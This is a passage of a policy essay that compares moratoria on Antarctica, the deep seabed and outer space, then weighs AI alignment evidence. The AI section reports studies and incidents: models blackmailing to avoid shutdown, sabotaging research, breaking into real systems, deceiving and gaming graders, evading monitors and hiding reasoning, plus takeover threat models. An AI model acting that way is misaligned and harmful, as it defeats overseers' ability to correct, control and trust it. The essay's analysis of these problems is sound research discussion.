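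Two years later the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that is probably the closest precedent for a moratorium on claims in space. Until an international regime for the deep seabed was established, states and companies were to refrain from exploiting it, and nobody was to recognise a claim to any part of it. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. But the resolution wasn't binding, and the countries best able to mine, including the United States and the Soviet Union, voted against it. It also didn't cover exploration, so companies spent the 1970s mapping the richest areas and testing machines.

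The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made the international seabed a shared resource. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), no state may claim sovereignty over it, mining must benefit humankind as a whole, and the proceeds must be shared fairly. Miners need a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which now has more than 170 members.

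The system limits what an early arrival can hold. A wealthy applicant that wants to explore for nodules usually has to propose two sites of similar value. The Authority keeps one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is supposed to run. Contractors for other minerals have to hand back part of their areas as they explore. In 2026 South Korea gave up a third of one area, and a German federal institute gave up three-quarters of another.

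The United States never joined the Convention. In 1980 Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets American companies get a licence to explore the international seabed and a permit to mine it. Congress meant the act as a stopgap until a treaty took effect, and allowed no commercial mining before 1988. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws. President Reagan then refused to sign the Convention, objecting among other things to its limits on production and its compulsory technology transfers.

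A 1994 agreement removed both and promised the United States a seat on the Authority's governing council if it joined. Most industrial countries then ratified the Convention, but the US Senate never has, so the United States won the concessions without taking on the obligations. The offer of a seat still stands. When the Authority elected new council members in July 2026, Italy pledged to give up its seat if the United States became a member.

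For about thirty years this hardly mattered, because nobody could make money from the nodules. According to the Environmental Law Institute, the US government has issued four exploration licences under the 1980 act and no mining permits. Companies surrendered two of the four, and Lockheed Martin holds the others.

### Waiting for rules that benefit everyone

The Authority has spent many years on regulations for commercial mining and still hasn't finished them. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors one of the contractors, invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete them, and the Authority missed the deadline. One reason for the delay is that "the benefit of humankind as a whole" is a complex value, which members have to turn into royalties, environmental thresholds, compensation for countries with mines on land, and protection for sites that matter to Indigenous peoples. At the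 July 2026 meeting, delegates couldn't agree on whether anyone can yet put a price on damage to ecosystems that scientists barely understand.

The specification gap can appear in institutions without any AI. The Antarctic parties took about two years to replace their failed convention with a mining ban, which is easy to state and check. Members of the International Seabed Authority have spent decades trying to specify a good way to mine. Meanwhile, a company with a much simpler goal looked for another way to start mining.

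Shortly before a council meeting ended in March 2025, delegates learned that the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, would apply to mine under US law. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up seabed permits, including those for international waters, to secure American mineral supplies and reduce dependence on rivals. According to its *Deep Seabed Mining* guidance for applicants, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the licensing system, revised its regulations in January 2026. Companies can now apply for a licence and a permit together, and The Metals Company did so almost at once.

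NOAA had not decided on this application by early November. In August it published *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice that the application contained everything the law requires, and scheduled a public hearing for October. Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) that the company expects a decision by mid-December.

The company has also applied to explore a second area of about 122,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Greece. It estimates that this area holds about a billion tonnes of nodules, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application*. NOAA has certified the application, which is a step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued in September because NOAA had not released any of the relevant documents, as the Center for Biological Diversity announced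 in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

The Authority has few ways to respond. Its Secretary-General warned that mining outside the Convention would violate international law, and many members agreed. American applicants have nonetheless asked for about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise. Members discussed asking an international court for an opinion on the legal consequences, but couldn't reach consensus.

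The Authority does have power over its own contractors, which include two subsidiaries of The Metals Company. In January 2026 it asked 21 contractors whether they had done anything that might break their obligations to the multilateral system. All reported no problems. The two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea over the inquiry. According to Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, these were the first contentious cases to reach the tribunal's seabed chamber.

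The judges ruled on 18 July (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). They let the inquiry continue but imposed procedural safeguards, which Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads as support for supervision within limits. That month, the Authority's council extended one subsidiary's exploration contract. Greenpeace complained that data from that contract had helped the parent company's application to the American regulator. If Greenpeace is right, the company used the shared system to gain a head start outside it.

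American courts have had more effect, though so far only in American waters. In November the government auctioned its first deep-sea mining leases, off American Samoa, days after a federal judge found that regulators had broken wildlife law (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). By the end of the month a court had halted the government's Pacific plans because regulators had failed to assess the risks to endangered animals (Common Dreams, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US*, 2026).

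That ruling doesn't cover the international seabed. But NOAA must complete an environmental impact statement before it issues any licence or permit there, so opponents could try similar lawsuits.

### Outer space

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating outer space through use or occupation, as well as through claims of sovereignty. All the major space powers are parties to the treaty. The ban looks stricter than the Antarctic Treaty, which left old claims in place, but it is weaker in practice because other articles of the Outer Space Treaty protect whatever a state builds.

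*Return to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, 2026) explains that under the Outer Space Treaty, a state keeps jurisdiction over its equipment and can put stations on the Moon. Other states must give notice before they visit, and must consult before doing anything that might interfere harmfully. These rules make sense only if a state can occupy ground without appropriating it, but nobody knows how long it can stay before its presence counts as appropriation. Equipment from the Apollo missions has been on the Moon for more than fifty years.

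Water ice may lie in a few dark craters near the lunar south pole, close to places with plenty of sunlight. A state that put a nuclear reactor there could keep others at a distance without claiming anything. NASA plans a 100-kilowatt reactor on the Moon by 2030. In August 2025 its acting head, Sean Duffy, said of the best part of the Moon, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Nelson and Schuman point out that no formal policy has adopted this language, but worry that other countries may respond to it by dropping multilateral rules.

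The Outer Space Treaty has no inspection body. Each state must authorise and supervise its own companies, and states can visit each other's lunar stations on a reciprocal basis. Under the Antarctic Treaty, any state with voting rights can inspect other states' stations without notice.

The 1979 Moon Agreement makes the Moon's resources the common heritage of humankind and forbids anyone to own them while they are in the ground. Its parties promise to set up a regime for mining when mining "is about to become feasible". MacAskill suggests a similar kind of trigger for new space treaties, but the Moon Agreement doesn't specify how to tell when that point has been reached or who should declare it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the agreement.

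The Moon Agreement has had only 17 parties since Saudi Arabia left in January 2024. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, thinks the country probably joined as a hedge, to have a say if countries ever discussed property in space. Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, six months before it gave notice of its withdrawal.

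Countries that want space mining have written their own rules. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract in space. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. These governments argue that owning extracted material is different from owning the ground, much as a fishing crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The distinction works for a few tonnes of lunar ice but not for an asteroid, because a company could extract the whole asteroid and so own all of it.

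The Artemis Accords, which about 60 countries had signed by early 2026, apply the same reasoning. Under the Accords, extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Signatories also intend to announce "safety zones" around their operations, where others should coordinate with them first. The Accords aren't binding, and neither China nor Russia has signed. They lead a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station. Radhish (2026), in *Space Resources*, weighs the two camps as options for India and considers space governance at a turning point.

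Talks at the United Nations are moving slowly. Freeland and Ahmed (2025) circulated *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* in July, with brackets around the wording still in dispute, including the word "exclusively" before "peaceful purposes". Their working group held eight more meetings during the 2026 session, according to the United Nations transcript *Outer Space*. The principles would only be recommendations. According to a United Nations transcript of another meeting that session, a delegation planning a permanent presence on the Moon argued that states need no further binding agreements. The working group's parent committee has trouble agreeing on much simpler things. The Secure World Foundation describes a long dispute in 2026 that began when the United States rejected the phrase "developing countries".

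### Plans for the Moon and calls to leave the treaty

American policy has moved further towards a race. An executive order of December 2025 seeks a return to the Moon by 2028, then a permanent outpost, and $50 billion of extra investment in American space markets. The Council on Foreign Relations is worried that the order doesn't mention the existing international rules. The Department of Energy has agreed to buy helium-3 from the Moon, for delivery by 2029. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would prioritize a lunar city, with an uncrewed landing as early as 2027.

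Some advocates want the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty. *Space Law for a Space Republic*, an essay in the conservative magazine The American Mind, points out that withdrawal requires only one year's notice. It argues that courts would be unlikely to interfere, since neither they nor Congress stopped President Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The essay concedes that rivals might leave too, but predicts that the prospect of profit will keep everyone peaceful. New Ideal's *Space Pioneers Need a New Homestead Plan* also favours withdrawal, arguing that settlers can't have secure property unless a government has sovereignty.

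The argument about profit is the weaker of the two. Countries with expensive equipment on the Moon would have something to lose from a war there, but profit makes it more tempting to claim the best places before anyone else arrives, which the treaty also prevents.

Another proposal would keep the treaty but remove much of its effect. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* recommends that governments recognise private claims to the land around any permanent settlement, so that the owners could sell that land. Supporters could argue that Article II was intact because no state would claim sovereignty, but the first company to build a base would still get the land.

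Advocates made these proposals, and the United States remains a party to the treaty. Its officials have found it easy to accept because it hasn't yet prevented them from doing anything they wanted to do.

### Does restraint last only while nothing is at stake?

| | Antarctica | Deep seabed | Outer space |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties froze | Territorial claims, then mining | Ownership, and mining without a contract | National ownership of territory |
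| Did the leading powers agree? | Yes | All but the United States | Yes in 1967, no in 1979 |
| Who checks | Inspectors from other countries | The Authority, largely from contractors' reports | Each state, for its own companies |
| Earliest lawful exit | 2053, for the mining ban | One year after notice | One year after notice |
| What happened as interest grew | A ban replaced planned mining rules | The United States revived its own licensing | States allowed ownership of extracted resources |
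| December 2026 | No mining | No commercial mining, American decision due | No commercial mining, no agreed regime |

States may leave resources alone while nobody can profit from them, and show less restraint once a capable country sees a gain. The history of the seabed fits this pattern well. Companies expected to mine it in the 1970s, and governments passed laws to let them, but the companies lost interest when metal prices fell. The Convention then looked secure for three decades, until the United States, the most powerful country outside it, decided to seek the minerals.

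But that decision didn't depend on a clear profit. The executive order was largely about rivals, and the price of 19 cents an acre reflects the chance that the resource is worthless. Duffy's remark about the Moon was also about getting there first. Restraint can evidently weaken as soon as a government fears that someone else will act first, well before anyone knows what the resource is worth.

States can be unwilling to give up claims to a resource even when nobody can profit from it yet. The major powers refused to join the Moon Agreement when lunar mining was decades away. They were willing to give up sovereignty over the Moon, which none of them could use, but not possible future income from it.

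Antarctica is the best evidence against the hypothesis. In 1988 the treaty parties had rules for mining ready to sign, but they ended up banning it instead. Australia, which claims about 42% of the continent, perhaps had the most to gain from mining, yet it helped to stop it. However, the option Australia gave up might never have been worth much, because oil was cheap at the time and two oil spills in early 1989, one of them in Antarctica, had turned the public against drilling.

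The seabed also offers some counter-evidence. As mining has come closer, more countries have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. By July 2026, 46 had done so, including France and Germany, which have exploration contracts. Contractors have also spent much less on exploration than they projected. They blame the lack of mining regulations, which suggests that unfinished rules can hold back investors who need to know they will own what they dig up.

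American law has restrained the American government as well. More than six months after The Metals Company filed its amended application, NOAA was still working through the hearings and reviews that the 1980 act requires. But only countries with independent courts have this kind of restraint, and a legislature can remove it. It can also serve a different purpose, as in the wildlife case, where the judge was protecting endangered animals rather than humankind's share of the seabed.

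None of the three regimes has faced a country that could clearly take a very valuable resource and keep it. The calm of the past sixty years is therefore weak evidence that a moratorium on space resources would hold if one company could build a swarm of solar collectors.

### A faster contest

These treaties took years to negotiate. A little over three years passed between the failed Antarctic convention and the signing of the ban. In that time, an economy that doubled every six months, a rate MacAskill considers, would grow more than 64-fold. The 13 years between the seabed moratorium and the Law of the Sea Convention would allow 26 doublings, or growth of about 67 million times, far more than Earth has room for. Even the one year's notice required to leave the Outer Space Treaty would allow fourfold growth.

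Lawsuits and public hearings would also be much less effective against self-replicating machines. An 18-month delay can ruin a mining company that has to pay for staff and ships, but it wouldn't stop machines already at work on an asteroid unless somebody could physically switch them off.

Defection also does limited damage on the seabed. If The Metals Company starts mining, it will gain nickel and money, and other countries may refuse to buy its metal or may start mining themselves. But it can't use the nodules to gain control of everything else, as a company that builds more mining machines out of asteroids could. The Authority's members could therefore argue about it for years and still have most of the seabed left.

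Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty may be the most useful provision to copy. A similar clause for space could establish that nothing anyone builds during a moratorium will count towards a claim afterwards. This would remove one reason to hurry, and unlike the Outer Space Treaty, it would directly address the bases that states are planning near the lunar south pole. The clause wouldn't stop anyone from growing, and a country that became powerful enough could ignore it.

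Rivals can agree quickly when the stakes seem remote, which is encouraging for supporters of a moratorium. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966 and signed it the following January, in the middle of the Cold War. Neither country could use what it was giving up at the time. That is still true of other star systems, but it is becoming less true of the Moon, where agencies and companies already have plans, budgets and preferred sites.

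## What current AI systems show about the specification gap

A moratorium that lasts until people can specify complex values needs somebody to declare that its condition has been met, as does the Moon Agreement's promise of mining rules. The moratorium could end when people can state those values, when developers can train an AI system to act on them in new situations, or when outsiders can verify that the developers have succeeded. These could happen years apart, so a treaty's drafters would have to choose which condition applies and who decides when it has been met.

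### Three possible end conditions

Complex values can be stated in a long document instead of a short rule. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has written a long "constitution" about how Claude should act and why. Anthropic can certify that this document describes what the company wants, but not that it represents anyone else. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could certify a statement of values for one country, and delegates from many countries could attempt one for the world. They would probably certify only that the statement was good enough to act on, since people may never agree completely.

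Developers will be the first to know whether they can train a system to act on such a statement, but they also have the most to gain from claiming success too early. Independent testers could instead certify that a system does so, using situations the developer had never seen. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets the demanding standard that an AI system should behave well even where it could get away with going rogue. Nobody can safely test this by giving a system a real chance to seize power, so testers have to infer whether it meets the standard from how it behaves when the stakes are lower.

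Verification has to convince people who don't trust the developer, above all rival governments. Their inspectors would need access to the model and its training records, and a way to check that the model they approved is the one running the mining machines. A joint inspectorate could do this, or each government could send its own experts. If a treaty required only successful training, rivals would have to trust a company's claim that it had succeeded, but requiring verification might keep the moratorium in place long after a company had succeeded, because the company couldn't prove its success.

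Current AI systems provide indirect evidence about the specification gap. The most direct test would be to train one copy of a model to earn money and another to serve what its users care about on reflection, then compare the results. But researchers have no agreed way to score the second copy, which is the difficulty the test is meant to measure.

### Work that computers can check and work that needs judgement

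AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5% on it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on a revised version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

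Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work in October, giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

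Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models again in November and none met Epoch's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. So two models can look equally capable on tests that are easy to score and still differ greatly at real work.

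The difference between 98% and 82% exaggerates the problem in some ways. A mathematics problem has one right answer, whereas Epoch wanted work it could use without corrections. The models' judgement is also improving quickly. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and the best average score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, if the graders were equally strict both times. Checkability also doesn't fully explain differences in performance. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, where computers can also check much of the work.

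These results show a gap in abilities, not in final values, which are what a system pursues for its own sake. A model that produces a cluttered chart may be doing its best to produce a clear one, and a model with excellent judgement could use that judgement for terrible ends. The ability gap still matters, because a system with poor judgement would serve complex values badly even if it were trying to serve them well. But the gap doesn't show whether developers are getting better at choosing what their systems try to do.

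### Teaching Claude why

The most detailed recent evidence on values comes from Anthropic. In an earlier study, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained before it published the blackmail scenario. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional situations that tempted it to do so.

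The table gives the average across the three. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the AI resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
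| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training the model on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations hardly helped. Examples that explained why the behaviour was good helped much more. In the advice examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. These examples still worked as well as the largest set in which the AI itself faced temptation, with less than a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader test of its behaviour.

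Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit survived later trial-and-error training, in which developers reward what works.

This is good evidence that developers can teach a model something more general than a list of forbidden acts. The test itself is less impressive, because most people would also refuse to blackmail an engineer, and refusing requires no view on what makes a good future. The engineer was fictional, and Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

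Some results are less encouraging. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers about their values when researchers asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think". So a model can learn to describe a set of values accurately without fully adopting them.

### How far the lessons carry

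Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on temptations like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. A moratorium that ended when a model passed a published test would invite the same mistake, because any developer that wanted the moratorium to end could train on the test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of safety research, points out that such training also makes the test less informative. Certifiers would have to keep their tests secret and replace them often.

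OpenAI tried something similar to Anthropic's document training, with worse results. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The bad documents made the model behave worse in situations like those described, but this effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason at length. In realistic conversations and tasks, the choice of documents made little difference. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so its results don't refute Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that other companies might find that details matter, and called for laboratories to replicate each other's work. A treaty shouldn't yet rely on a method that has worked at only one of the two companies.

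Anthropic has since become more cautious too. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, increasingly has to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

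Some of these attacks are examples of a failure to generalise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In training, it is easy to score whether a model has broken into a system, but much harder to reward it for noticing that the exercise has gone wrong and stopping.

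### Training without an answer key

When a computer can't check an answer, developers can train a *preference model* to predict which answers people would rate highly, or use a language model to grade answers against written principles. Either way, the system being trained learns to produce answers that get high scores, which helps only to the extent that the scores are right.

Kutasov and colleagues compared some of these substitutes. Choosing training examples with Anthropic's preference model gave worse results than simply asking a language model to remove examples of bad behaviour. They think the preference model poorly captured how an AI should behave in such situations. They had much more success when Claude reread each piece of advice alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

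A written statement of values and a capable model can therefore partly replace an answer key. But the researchers don't claim that their methods would prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developer wanted. They say aligning the most advanced models will also require rewards that are consistent with the constitution throughout training, which they don't yet know how to provide.

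Today's models sometimes fool their graders. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the systems had achieved things they hadn't. Occasionally this worked even on AI reviewers that had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Some systems recruited their own reviewers and gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical. Reviewers' ratings were a surprisingly poor guide to a system's progress, partly because systems that cheated and exaggerated got less done. These observations come from everyday use, so they don't show how common the problem is. In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests another weakness in AI graders.

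The same difficulty affects research on closing the gap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent could read the literature, propose a method, train a model for about 30 minutes and try again. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on the same problems. The best AI methods beat the researchers' methods and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

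This could greatly speed up safety research, but public benchmarks can measure the ten problems. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, because on harder problems the people judging an AI researcher's work could miss its mistakes. If AI does most of the research, the parts of the specification gap that are easy to measure may close in months while the rest remains open.

### Verifying what a model values

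Verification looks furthest away, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI, the speaker recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but had realised that they were tests.

Even if a model behaves the same in tests as it does elsewhere, good test results can't rule out rare misbehaviour. If it misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that made a million decisions while mining asteroids might misbehave 3,000 times. This calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet, and they aren't if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

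Inspectors could look inside the model instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in ordinary language, and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain real information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

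Another way of monitoring models, reading the reasoning that many of them write out before they answer for signs of trouble, is getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. OpenAI's launch page still calls Astra the most aligned model in the world, but a rival government would want better evidence than the company's own claim.

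A complete account of a model's inner workings is also unlikely soon. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards more practical problems. AI systems that help with inspection may also need monitoring. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists recent case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels that people use to monitor AI.

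*Returning to ARC*, an essay on approaches to AI safety, says that even optimists expect monitoring to fail at some point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when this will happen, and many methods might fail at about the same time. Verification may therefore be possible only for a while, so waiting longer wouldn't necessarily make it easier.

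### A short gap or a lasting one

On an optimistic reading of this evidence, most of the gap has already closed. Language models learn about love, fairness, grief and art from huge amounts of human writing, so nobody has to reduce these things to rules first. Claude wrote and corrected much of the material that Anthropic used to improve Claude's behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) wrote that most current models are pretty well aligned. Hubinger thought it would be a close call whether to choose what Claude 3 Opus or what a median person would want after ideal reflection, but would probably pick Claude.

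If this is right, the delay might need to last only a few years, mostly to make training reliable and develop ways to verify it. A 20-year moratorium would then be a mistake, since groups with simpler goals could keep growing on Earth long after the reason for waiting had gone. Governments would do better to agree on a short moratorium and renew it only if inspectors still couldn't verify the systems.

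On a pessimistic reading, models understand complex values, but training still rewards whatever developers can score. Hubinger likes today's models but remains very worried about future ones. Christiano, who is more alarmed, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In such a takeover, AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and making the decisions that matter, and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

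He gave more detail that month in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and he puts the chance that developers build it within a year, if they don't slow down, at about one in three. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during an intelligence explosion. These are one expert's judgements, but he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback.

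If Christiano is right, nobody can sensibly fix the length of a wait in advance. By the end of a five-year moratorium, models might pass every test while still pursuing high scores. Governments would have to extend it until they had evidence that didn't depend on the models' good behaviour under observation, and they might never get it. They would also have to slow AI development, because a ban that covered only space would do little to stop a takeover on Earth.

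The evidence supports the optimists' claims about what AI systems understand more than their claims about what motivates them. Today's models can discuss a good life better than any earlier software, and Anthropic's experiments show that this understanding can change how they act, but the OpenAI results and the break-ins show that it often doesn't. For a treaty between rivals, though, the length of the wait depends less on which side is right than on when one government can show another that its AI systems are safe to operate freely on an asteroid, which no government can do yet.
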